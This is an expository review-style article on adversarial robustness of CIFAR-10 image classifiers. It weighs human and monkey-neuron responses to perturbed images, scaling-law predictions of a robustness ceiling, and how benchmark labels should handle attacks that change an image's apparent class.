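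Small pictures may be a special case. In the same measurements, people were typically most sensitive to noise at about 28 to 56 cycles per picture. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and can show at most 16 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. It therefore lacks the detail that people normally rely on most, so viewers have to use coarser information.

Subramanian and colleagues found that the networks' bands were centred on low frequencies, which fits earlier evidence that robust networks depend mainly on coarse information. Shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 may make people rely on the same information, and an attack on it would then leave them little else to recognise the image by. This is a conjecture, because the experiment used 224-by-224 photographs and people may shift to a different band when they look at small ones.

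### Neurons in the monkey visual system

Bartoldson and colleagues also cited evidence that adversarial perturbations affect neurons in other primates. Guo and colleagues recorded from neurons in inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. These neurons roughly correspond to the units just before a network's output.

The team couldn't calculate gradients through a monkey's brain, so they fitted a robust network to the responses at 21 recording sites in a monkey, each picking up activity from a few nearby neurons, and attacked the fitted model instead. They then showed the monkey the perturbed pictures, refitted the model to the new responses, and repeated this over six days. For the smallest perturbations, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

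For perturbations of equal size, the neurons' responses changed about a tenth as much as those of units in a standard ResNet-50, relative to their normal range. Units in two robust networks changed slightly less than the neurons. The real gap between the neurons and the robust units must be at least this large, because an attack through an imperfect model can only underestimate a neuron's sensitivity.

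Very small changes to a picture could reverse a neuron's preferences. At one site that normally responded weakly to dogs, a perturbation of length 2.5 made dog pictures evoke as strong a response as pictures from the site's preferred class. The average length needed across sites was about 4, or 2.6 levels on the common scale. At a length of 10, pictures from the least preferred classes made the neurons respond more strongly than unaltered pictures from the most preferred ones. Yet the altered pictures usually did not look like the preferred class.

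A neuron's response can therefore change a lot without the animal, or a person, seeing a different object. In a separate test, 50 people judged whether two briefly shown pictures were identical. For perturbations of length 1, which did change the neurons' responses, people were right 51% of the time, barely above chance.

Guo and colleagues suggested that later processing might correct the errors of individual neurons by combining signals from many neurons, or that primate vision might be less robust than everyone assumed. The later experiment on people supports a mixture of both explanations, because people changed their answers, but only at perturbation budgets several times larger than those that redirected single recording sites.

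In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested how precisely such perturbations can control neural activity. In six experiments on three monkeys, they used a network to design subtle changes meant to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting the others. For targets that combined several sites, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended one. The model predicted which targets would be easiest to reach but overestimated the size of the effect.

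According to the model, no single perturbation would work on every picture, so each had to be fitted to its own photograph. This helps explain why the upside-down perturbations in the brief-exposure experiments were such weak attacks, and why earlier studies using random noise had found these neurons so stable. The monkey experiments measured neural activity, not what the animals saw, so they make transfer from robust networks to people more plausible but don't show that any label changed.

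### Where people and robust networks disagree

An attack that fools both a network and a person shows that they rely on some of the same features, but not that they would agree about other pictures. A stricter test is to show people pictures on which two networks disagree and see which network they agree with.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this with networks trained on CIFAR-10. They began with random noise and adjusted it until one network confidently detected, say, a cat and another a horse. Sixty people then rated how likely each picture was to contain each of the ten classes, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could give high ratings to several classes, so they did not have to choose when a picture looked like both a cat and a horse.

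Pictures designed to make two standard networks disagree looked like nothing in particular, but when one of the networks was robust, the class it chose was often visible. On these pictures, the ratings of two robust networks correlated with people's at about 0.34, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for three standard networks. A network that also learned to model what CIFAR-10 images look like reached 0.35, which was not significantly different from the robust networks. People predicted one another's ratings significantly better than any network did.

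Robust training made the networks respond more like people to strange pictures but less like people to ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On the ordinary images, the robust networks' correlations with people were 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.80 to 0.89 for the standard networks. This was partly because the robust networks made more mistakes on those images, with error rates of 13% and 18% compared with 4% to 7%.

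The instructions may have raised the robust networks' scores. After some people in pilot runs gave zero ratings to everything unnatural, Golan and colleagues told participants that every picture contained hints of at least one class, and offered a bonus for finding them. People are more likely to see a faint cat if they know one may be there. But the same instructions applied to pictures made with standard networks, and people found little in those.

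Pictures made from noise are an extreme case, because a network trained only to distinguish ten kinds of object has had no training on pictures that contain none of them. Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by using an image generator that produces object-like forms. Even so, each of their four robust networks matched people's answers only about half the time on pictures designed to make it and another network give different answers.

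The design fixed the networks' average score at 50%, but one network could still have scored well above the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared a single network's preferences and answered with a realistic amount of inconsistency. That network matched the simulated answers 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, even though the pictures were designed to make it disagree with the others. None of the four networks matched real people's answers nearly that often.

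Even when all ten viewers of a picture gave the same answer, the networks matched it only 45% to 55% of the time, and they did no better on answers that people marked as certain, so confusing pictures don't explain the mismatch. An analysis that accounted for how strongly networks and people preferred each answer found a weak similarity for the two convolutional networks and no clear similarity for the other two.

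Each network matched people more often, 65% to 72% of the time, on pictures designed to make other networks disagree. Much of the disagreement between networks and people, but not all of it, was therefore specific to the attacked network.

These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues because the two experiments selected pictures in different ways. Suppose that two networks and a person all use ears and body shape to tell dogs from horses, but weight them differently. If an attack on one network makes both the ears and the body more dog-like, all three observers will move towards "dog" because they share those features. An experiment that searches for disagreement instead selects mixtures, such as a horse's body with a dog's ears, that one network calls a dog and the other a horse. The person can agree with only one network, and which one will vary from picture to picture,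 depending on where each observer draws the boundary between dogs and horses.

Reznik and colleagues add that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs. It does not constrain where the boundaries between classes lie elsewhere, and the generated pictures were not limited to that distance. This is probably part of the explanation, but the perturbations that changed 90% of people's answers also went far beyond the distance used in training. Adversarial training must therefore teach some features that stay meaningful to people at larger distances, at least when the attack starts from a real picture.

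A network's robustness score also poorly predicts how closely it matches people. Among the 17 robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested but did not use to make the pictures, neither accuracy under attack nor accuracy on unaltered pictures correlated significantly with human agreement. That comparison doesn't cover the wider range from standard to robust networks, but Gaziv and colleagues also found that the network trained at the largest budget was not the most effective at changing people's answers. If a CIFAR-10 network resisted more attacks than the Livermore one, the images that still fooled it would not necessarily be more likely to fool people.

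## The predicted ceiling for networks and its match with the human figure

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted the ceiling of about 90% using a formula they fitted to more than 200 training runs, which varied in network size and amount of data. This prediction prompted the experiment on people. They see its agreement with the human estimate as a sign that invalid images limit both networks and people.

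### The formula

The formula comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget when training language models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the network's loss on the test set, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The team estimated the constants as A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

A/N^α is the loss from having too small a network, and B/D^β is the loss from having too few training images. Doubling the number of weights cuts the first term by about 15%, and doubling the number of images does the same to the second. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and training set.

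The training images for these runs were synthetic, so their quality matters too. The team measured it by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between a generator's images and real ones. Lower is better, and 0 means no measurable difference. The seven generator settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. To allow for quality, the formula replaces E and B with adjusted values, which simplify to:

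$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16} \qquad\qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}$$

Poorer images therefore raise the loss that never goes away, and leave less for additional images to remove.

For the team's best network, with 366 million weights, 500 million training examples and an FID of about 1.65, the formula gives a loss of about 0.695. Limited network size accounts for 0.059 of this and limited data for 0.075. A larger network and more images of the same quality could therefore remove only about a fifth of the loss, leaving 0.561.

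The team estimated the five basic constants from 40 runs on one generator's images, and the two quality exponents from three other settings. The formula predicted the losses well for two settings it had not been fitted to, so it is a good guide within the range of the experiments.

### From loss to accuracy

A straight line converts loss into accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times L$$

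For the best network, the fitted line gives 73.7%, which matches its AutoAttack score to one decimal place. The match looks slightly better than it is, because the team fitted the line to accuracy under 40-step PGD, a weaker attack that usually gives accuracy about one point higher.

When N and D are infinite, only the remainder is left, and it sets the ceiling. With perfect synthetic images, the predicted ceiling on accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or 89.8%.

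The team also fitted a more elaborate formula, in which poor images create a bottleneck that extra data can't overcome:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q \times \mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E'$$

This bottleneck formula has a remainder of 0.52 with perfect images. With real generators, the term containing Q is also nonzero, so it has to be added to E′.

| Formula | Training images | Loss that remains | Predicted ceiling |
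|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Bottleneck | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| Main | Existing generator (FID 1.76) | 0.56 | 83.8% |
| Bottleneck | Existing generator (FID 1.76) | 0.55 + 0.07 | 79.3% |

The 90% ceiling thus holds only under one formula and with a generator that doesn't exist. With images that developers can make, the predicted ceiling is 79% to 84%, well below the human figure.

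The bottleneck formula is also a weak check on the main one. Its published values for A, B and κ (6.0, 7,000 and 0.6) were all among the starting values for the team's search, so the search may have barely changed them. For E, the team used only 0.5 and 0.6 as starting values.

A third method in the study has no ceiling because it fits a power law without a constant term to the lowest loss reached at each level of computation. For a training run of 10²⁵ operations on the images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50, or 88% accuracy. The main formula predicts 80% for the same run and a maximum of 84% for any run on those images. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the three methods' results as similar, which is fair for their advice on network size but not for the ceiling.

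### 10³⁰ operations

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a network to human accuracy would require roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That training would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 chips, the leading AI processors of the time.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. The figure is higher partly because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, and partly because training runs a ten-step attack on every image, which makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. By this formula, the team's best network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, and 10³⁰ is about 700 million times as many. The fitted constants imply that 10³⁰ operations would be best used to train a network of about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion images.

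Taken literally, the published constants predict that 10³⁰ operations would reach only about 88.7%, short of the human estimate of 90.46%. The 89.8% ceiling is also slightly below the human estimate. The 10³⁰ figure is therefore better read as the compute needed to get within a point or two of human performance.

The computation needed to match human accuracy is also extremely sensitive to the figure used for that accuracy, because the curve is so flat near the top. Halving the remaining removable loss takes about 370 times as much computation. If people's true accuracy is 88%, which is within the corrected range of 87% to 90%, the requirement falls to about 10²⁸ operations, or some 36 years on the same chips. At 87%, it is about 3 × 10²⁶, or less than a year. These numbers are rough because the constants are rounded, but a three-point difference in human accuracy clearly affects the time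 needed more than any likely improvement in hardware.

### Do invalid images explain both limits?

If the remainder E is real, even an infinitely large network will misclassify some attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this to invalid images. An attack that removes the horse from a picture leaves nothing for a person or a network to recognise, so both should fail except by luck. Consistent with this, people's estimated accuracy was close to the predicted ceiling, and it rose to 96.46% when the team removed the 727 invalid images from the test set.

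The match between the predicted ceiling and the human figure makes a common cause plausible, but the human and network error totals include different mistakes. Roughly 30 to 40% of people's mistakes would have happened without the attack, whereas the best standard networks make almost no mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 images. If networks failed only on the invalid images, their ceiling would be 92.7%. The main formula predicts a ceiling three points lower than that with perfect images and about nine points lower with existing ones, and the invalid images don't explain these gaps.

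The two figures also describe different attacks. People saw attacks on one particular network, but the ceiling is for an infinitely large network, for which AutoAttack would compute new perturbations. Attacks on more robust networks don't always affect people more, so the share of invalid images could be higher or lower than 7%.

An invalid image doesn't force a network to fail, either. Photographs of different classes are much more than 8 levels apart, so a classifier could in principle find the nearest original photograph and recover "horse" from a picture in which everyone sees a dog. The benchmark would count that answer as correct. Nobody knows how to train a network that does this for new photographs, but because it is possible in principle, invalid images alone can't prove that perfect robust accuracy is impossible.

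The team could test its explanation more directly by refitting the formula without invalid images. If those images are the cause, most of the remainder should disappear. Raters would have to look at attacks on several of the trained networks, since the list of 727 covers only one.

### A long extrapolation

According to the main formula, the networks used for the basic fit had losses from about 0.94 down to 0.73, or accuracies from 56% to 71%. The ceiling is at a loss of 0.48, about 0.25 below the best of these networks, which is more than the gap of about 0.21 between the best and the worst.

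The line fits the observed networks closely (R² = 0.98), but the relationship can't remain linear down to zero loss, because the line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at zero. If the relationship bends before the loss falls to 0.48, the ceiling could be several points higher or lower than predicted.

A network can also have some loss remaining without making any mistakes. The team used the TRADES loss, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any change the attack causes in the network's output. A network that gave the original label a probability of 62% on every image, attacked or not, would have a loss of −ln(0.62), or about 0.48, and an accuracy of 100%.

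This is plausible because robust networks have unusually low confidence. Salvatore and colleagues report that these networks typically assign a probability of only 60 to 70% to their answer on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly. Some of E may therefore reflect low confidence. Fitting a curve directly to accuracy would avoid this problem, but it would also require an assumption about whether a ceiling exists.

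Estimates of E can be fragile even when the formula is sound. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the original language-model formula to 240 data points and got significantly different values for β and E, while A, B and α were statistically compatible with the published values. The Livermore team used the same kind of search, which starts from a grid of values and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the limits and spacing of the original grid "entirely heuristic".

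*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's rule for dividing a compute budget between network size and data holds under various changes to the analysis. But that rule depends on the other four constants and not on E, so it could be right even if the predicted ceiling is wrong. The same applies to the Livermore study's recommendation to train smaller networks on more data, which produced a record score.

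### Scaling studies since 2024

All the networks in the Livermore fit were WideResNets. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, a kind of self-attention network, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The smaller transformer reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 72.52% when trained three times as long. The larger one reached 74.97% after five times the original training, slightly better than the Livermore network, and used 50 million synthetic images instead of 300 million.

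The constants therefore differ for other designs. But 75% is below every ceiling in the table, and a curve still rising at 75% could level off at 80% or 95%.

Changes in the training method can also raise accuracy without a larger network or more images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers to imitate the image generator's internal features as well as to learn from its pictures. This raised a transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% with 50 million synthetic images, and a WideResNet's from 55.27% to 57.71% without any. They also doubt that image quality is the main reason synthetic data helps. If it isn't, there is much less basis for extrapolating to an FID of zero, which accounts for six points of the main formula's ceiling.

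*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* measured a different kind of robustness, using attacks that had no perturbation budget and used no gradients. Across 36 vision models, these attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in training data. The paper fitted a straight line in the logarithm of the data, which has no ceiling below perfect robustness, but the lack of a ceiling also comes from the choice of formula.

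*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used adversarial training to cut the success rate of a gradient-based attack on spam-detecting language models to below 10%. A model ten times as large needed only about four times as much computation to reach that level. Training against a weaker attack did not reach it at any model size. The result is weak evidence about CIFAR-10, because text has no equivalent of an 8-level limit on pixel changes in a small image, but it shows that scaling is more promising in some settings than in others.

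Other papers derive ceilings from the overlap between classes. If some pictures could reasonably carry either of two labels, no classifier can always be right, and requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each picture lowers the ceiling further. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) notes that human annotators disagree about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimated that overlap must cause errors on at least 25% of CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. The estimate applies to certified accuracy, which counts an image only if a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget can succeed.

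Yet the best transformer trained by Huang and colleagues keeps 91.74% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. Either AutoAttack misses successful perturbations for about a sixth of the test images, or the overlap estimate is much too high. The second seems more likely, which is a reason to be cautious about ceilings derived from a model of the data.

Networks may also improve slowly because robustness is hard to learn. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a problem where an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but a robust one, though it exists, takes an exponential amount of data to learn. They also found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance on CIFAR-10. Over the range that is practical to test, slow progress could look much like a ceiling.

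Salvatore and colleagues found another sign that networks are still limited by their own learning. They generated images that a network confidently assigns to a class and estimated how many independent directions those images vary in. The estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust networks, including the Livermore one. Real photographs of a class vary in about 10. Most images that even robust networks confidently classify as a cat or a truck look like noise to people, and this problem is separate from attacks making test images invalid.

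*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the Livermore group, cites the 2024 study as evidence that scaling up existing adversarial training is highly inefficient. The group instead gave models that handle both images and text more computation while answering, which helped mainly when the models were already fairly robust. The scaling formula has no term for this kind of computation, so its ceiling doesn't apply. But longer reasoning could recover an invalid image's original label only if the model can detect traces of the original class that people miss.

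## Human accuracy as the standard for robustness

When most people call an adversarially perturbed image of a horse a dog, either they or the label "horse" must be wrong. The interpretation of every robust accuracy score depends on which is wrong, because the standard test compares each answer with the original label.

### Is the person wrong, or the label?

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, not as one on which machines and people disagree. If people's answers determined what was correct, no attack could fool a person. The team gives the example of whether a number is prime, a question with a correct answer that people in a hurry would often get wrong. Pictures are harder, because a perturbed picture is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene and its real class is unclear, so the team defaulted to the clean image's label.

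Bartoldson and colleagues argue that an attack can make an image's original label wrong. If the attack has made a horse look like a dog, or left nothing recognisable, a network that doesn't answer "horse" has not failed in any useful sense. Keeping the original label makes networks look further from human performance than they are. Fort reached a similar view after a lecture audience at EPFL agreed with the attacked classifier. He proposed asking whether a perturbation has changed the features that people use to classify an image.

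The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Elsayed and colleagues relied on the original label because people with unlimited time still saw that class, but people don't see the original class in invalid images.

The students who labelled CIFAR-10 went by what each picture shows, and by that test the horse picture that the attack made look like a dog belongs under "dog". One can still defend "horse" on the grounds that the camera recorded a horse and the attack changed no colour value by more than 8 levels. On this view, a person who sees a dog has been fooled. The view is coherent, because photographs of different classes differ too much for attacks of this size to turn two of them into the same picture.

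Ambiguous images need different treatment. Suppose an attack turns a bird into a brownish smear. The original label is "bird", but the students who labelled CIFAR-10 would have discarded the picture, since no class name is a likely answer. If a network answers "frog", marking it correct would be as arbitrary as marking it wrong, because people can't see a frog or any other class in the image.

The original image's label is the right standard for some purposes. An investigator who wants to know what a camera recorded needs the answer "horse" if it recorded a horse, whatever the tampered picture looks like. What people see is the better standard for a score that compares networks with human vision. This supports Bartoldson and colleagues' position on deceptive images, and it means that ambiguous images have no correct answer.

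Bartoldson and colleagues reject the original labels of these pictures, but not consistently. They present the pictures as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception" and describe the answer that people and the network share as incorrect. If "horse" no longer fits, people who say "dog" have made no error. The 90.46% estimate also counts those answers as human errors, so it relies on the rejected labels.

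### When a picture changes class and the network's answer does not

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, gave definitions that separate these cases. They assume a labelling oracle O, an ideal judge that gives every picture its true class, or the symbol ⊥ if it has none. In experiments, a panel of people stands in for the oracle. For a picture x that a network f classifies correctly, and an altered version x* within the budget, they define two kinds of failure:

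- In a *sensitivity* adversarial example, the network's answer changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x). Researchers assume that the oracle's label has stayed the same.
- In an *invariance* adversarial example, the oracle's label changes to another class but the network's answer does not: O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and f(x*) = f(x).

For an attacked horse, the possible outcomes are these:

| What people see | Network's answer | Scored by the original label | Scored by what people see |
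|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Horse | Correct | Correct |
| Horse | Dog | Wrong | Wrong |
| Dog | Dog | Wrong | Correct |
| Dog | Horse | Correct | Wrong |
| Nothing clear | Horse | Correct | No correct answer |
| Nothing clear | Dog | Wrong | No correct answer |

If a picture of a horse is perturbed so that people see a dog, the image is deceptive when the network also answers "dog" and an invariance example when the network still answers "horse". The Livermore experiment could not find any invariance examples, because its raters saw only pictures that the network had got wrong. If any are among the other 7,371 pictures, the benchmark counts them as correct. AutoAttack would not find them either, since it searches only for changes in the network's answer.

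Tramèr and colleagues searched for invariance examples in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, found the closest match, and changed the test digit to resemble it as far as the budget allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same budget. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

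With a budget of 0.4 of the pixel range, 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones succeeded. The team then tested them on a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any perturbation of that size. The network agreed with people on only 60% of the automated examples (63% in the paper's detailed results) and 12% of the hand-made ones.

A network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these scores, since people gave a new label to 37% and 88% of the pictures. The certified network did give the original label on 96% of the automated examples. The proof is still valid, because it guarantees that the network's answer stays constant, even on digits that people now read differently.

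The MNIST budget is 102 levels out of 255, nearly 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the experiment shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharif and colleagues in which CIFAR-10 perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and warn that defences trained at 32/255 might already ignore real changes of class. The Livermore result suggests that the same concern applies to a minority of images at 8/255.

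Robust training made the mismatch worse. On altered digits that had changed people's answers at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. These percentages are rough because only 21 of the 100 automated examples had reached the 70% threshold at 0.3. But across networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained at larger budgets also agreed with people less often about digits whose class had changed.

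### How copied labels train in errors

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier that gives every picture the same answer is the extreme case of invariance. No perturbation can change its answer, yet it misses every real difference between classes. It would score only 10% on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training does train a network to keep its answer constant within a perturbation budget around each training photograph. If that budget includes pictures that people would put in another class, the network learns to ignore whatever makes them look different.

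Suppose a training attack shortens a horse's muzzle and adds the hint of a floppy ear, but the picture keeps the label "horse". The network can reduce its loss by giving less weight to muzzles and ears. To stay accurate, it must then rely on features the attack can't remove, such as a large body on a green background. That clue works on most photographs in the dataset, but it would also fit a large dog on a lawn.

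Tramèr and colleagues call such clues overly robust features. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives perturbations of 0.4, although brightness is not what makes a digit an 8. They also built a small mathematical example in which the error is easy to follow. Each input has a true class z, either +1 or −1. One feature, x₁ = z/2, defines the class. Another, x₂, is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class with probability

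$$P(x_2 = z) = \frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

In the real world, k might be 100, so x₂ is right only 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to remove odd cases, which makes incidental clues look more reliable. If this lowers k to 1.02, x₂ is right 99% of the time in the dataset.

An attack that can change each feature by up to 0.6 can turn x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, which reverses the true class, but it can only reduce x₂ from 1 to 0.4, which leaves its sign unchanged. A network that uses x₂ alone therefore scores 99% on the robustness benchmark, although it barely beats chance outside the dataset. A network that uses x₁ always gives the true class, but the benchmark counts its answer as an error whenever the attack reverses that class.

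Training on CIFAR-10 with larger perturbation budgets lowers accuracy, which fits this account. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, compared networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255. With PGD training, accuracy on clean images fell from 81.1% to 64.9% at the larger budget. With TRADES, it fell from 80.5% to 75.3%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 49.4% to 35.1%. They attribute the losses to conflicting labels, and show a frog that looks partly like a deer after a 16/255 attack but is still labeled "frog" in training. Larger perturbations are also harder to learn, so wrong labels may explain only part of the loss.

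At 8/255 the harm is probably much smaller. If the share of invalid images in training resembled the 7% in the Livermore test set, the other 93% would still be useful for training. Gaziv and colleagues also found that networks trained this way respond more to the shapes that people use. But nobody has measured how many training images are invalid, or how much removing them would improve a network.

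### Three meanings of human-level robustness

Researchers can compare networks with people by three standards, which give different answers:

| Standard | Correct answer | Target of the attack | Results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original label | The dataset's class | The network | Network 73.71%, people roughly 87% to 90% |
| Agreement with a human majority | What most people see in the attacked image | The network | Network about 77% or 80%, on generous assumptions |
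| Resistance to a personal attack | The original label, or what other people see | The person being tested | None |

Agreement with a human majority can only be estimated from the published counts. If people see the original class in all 7,371 images that the network got right, the network agrees with most people on those images and on about 280 deceptive ones, or about 7,650 of 10,000 (77%). Leaving out the ambiguous images, which have no correct answer, raises the figure to 80%. Any invariance examples among the unseen images would lower both figures. Agreement can be much lower on other images. Reznik and colleagues found robust networks near chance on images designed to make the networks disagree, although people largely agreed with one another.

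The closest human equivalent of a network's robust accuracy is a person's accuracy on images perturbed to fool that person in particular. To measure it, an experimenter would have to find the perturbation within the allowed size limit that is most likely to mislead that person. For a network, the experimenter can use the gradient to guide this search, but nobody can compute a gradient through a brain.

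An attack that needs only answers could in principle be run on a person, but it would be infeasible in practice. Square Attack sends a network up to 5,000 queries per image. At two seconds per answer, a person would need almost three hours to answer that many queries for one image, and more than three years without a break for the whole test set. Square Attack also uses the network's scores for every class, while a person gives only a class name. After seeing a few versions of the same image, the person would also remember it, so later answers would no longer depend on the picture alone.

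An experimenter could instead train a network to predict one person's answers and attack that network, much as Guo and colleagues attacked a model of a monkey's neurons. This would give only an upper limit on the person's robustness, because an imperfect model would miss some successful perturbations. The experimenter would also need a correct answer from a source other than the person under attack, which could be other people. If an attack made Anna say "dog" while nearly everyone else still saw a horse, it would have exploited a weakness in Anna's vision without changing the picture's class.

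AutoAttack targeted the Livermore network, not the raters, so the 90% figure does not measure human robustness. For the same reason, GPT-4's estimate of 85.31%, almost 12 points above the network's score, is not evidence of greater robustness.

The team's calculation also guarantees that people score at least as high as the network, because it credits every rater with the 7,371 images that the network got right. Nobody can score below 73.71%, and someone who guessed at random on the rest would get 76.3%. The informative result is the 64% that people scored on the images the network got wrong.

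### Repairing the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. This leaves 9,273 images, and the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% without a single additional correct answer:

$$\frac{7371}{10000} = 73.71\% \qquad\qquad \frac{7371}{9273} = 79.49\%$$

Removing the invalid images raises the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, which is a more sensible maximum. The network's score also rises, so the gap stays at about 17 points. As a share of the human figure, the network's score increases only slightly, from 81.5% to 82.4%.

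The shortened test may also favour the network used to create it. The Livermore network got all 727 removed images wrong, so it loses no correct answers. Suppose another network also scores 73.71% on the full test, but gets 227 of those 727 right. Without them, it would score 77.0%, more than two points behind the Livermore network. Those 227 answers may well have been legitimate, because AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for every network. A horse may look like a dog after an attack on one network but still clearly look like a horse after an attack on another. Removing the same photographs for every network is therefore not a fair way to exclude invalid images.

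A better procedure would have people label each network's own failures. For a network with 2,629 failures, collecting ten labels per picture would take about 130 people labeling 200 pictures each, and would cost $200 to $400 at the rates earlier online studies paid. The raters should also see a sample of the network's successes, to catch pictures that the network still labels as a horse but people no longer do.

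The same answers could be used to relabel the pictures instead of removing them. The network's answer to a deceptive image would then count as correct, and an ambiguous image would get no label. The new labels would be closer to what people see, but they would apply only to those exact pictures. Testing later networks on the relabelled set would measure their resistance to old attacks on another network, which is a much easier test.

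A smaller budget would be simpler, and would produce fewer invalid images. But no single budget suits every picture. Tramèr and colleagues define the distance from a picture x with label y to the nearest change of class as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\left\{\lVert \Delta \rVert : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\right\}$$

This distance may be a few levels for a grey bird in fog and far more than 8 for a black horse on snow. A budget small enough not to change the bird's apparent class would exclude many harmless perturbations of the horse that a good network should withstand. Addepalli and colleagues also found that an image's contrast was linked to whether an attack of a given size could change its apparent class.

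How easily people see a perturbation depends on where it is and how much of the image it covers, as well as on how much it changes each value. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports an experiment in which 42 people increased a perturbation until they could just see it. The median threshold was 62 levels when the perturbation altered 288 red values scattered over a photograph of a cat, and 37 when it altered 288 red values around the cat's eyes. It was 35 for a small rectangle altered in all three colours and 12 for a large one. A limit on the largest change to any value does not account for these differences, although the experiment measured when people noticed a change, not when they would label the image differently.

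A better distance measure is unlikely to solve the problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a measure that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

That result also limits attacks that must preserve the original class, which Bartoldson and colleagues recommend. To enforce the rule, the attacker needs a way to recognise the class, and a perfect one would make the benchmark unnecessary. An imperfect one can still help. Addepalli and colleagues make their attack maximise

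$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x^*, y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x^*)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, and LPIPS is the distance between the two pictures' network features. A larger λ gives a picture that looks more like the original. The team found that LPIPS could separate perturbations that changed the apparent class from those that did not when it was computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with a standard one. They checked this by eye and did not run an experiment on other people.

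They also assumed that 8/255 perturbations on CIFAR-10 never change what a person sees, and reserved their special treatment for larger ones. The Livermore result contradicts this. The assumption may have been closer to the truth in 2022 than it is for the best networks now, partly because they worked with weaker networks, whose attacks perhaps changed the pictures in less meaningful ways.

Any attack that claims to preserve the class therefore needs to be tested on people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested six participants and took their accuracy of over 93% as confirmation that its geometric masks left the objects recognisable. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a fuller protocol for attacks without a norm limit, where no perturbation budget gives even a rough guarantee that the class is preserved, but it tests whether people can tell that a picture has been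 altered. A robustness benchmark needs to test what people think the picture shows, because they can notice an alteration that leaves the class intact and miss one that changes it.

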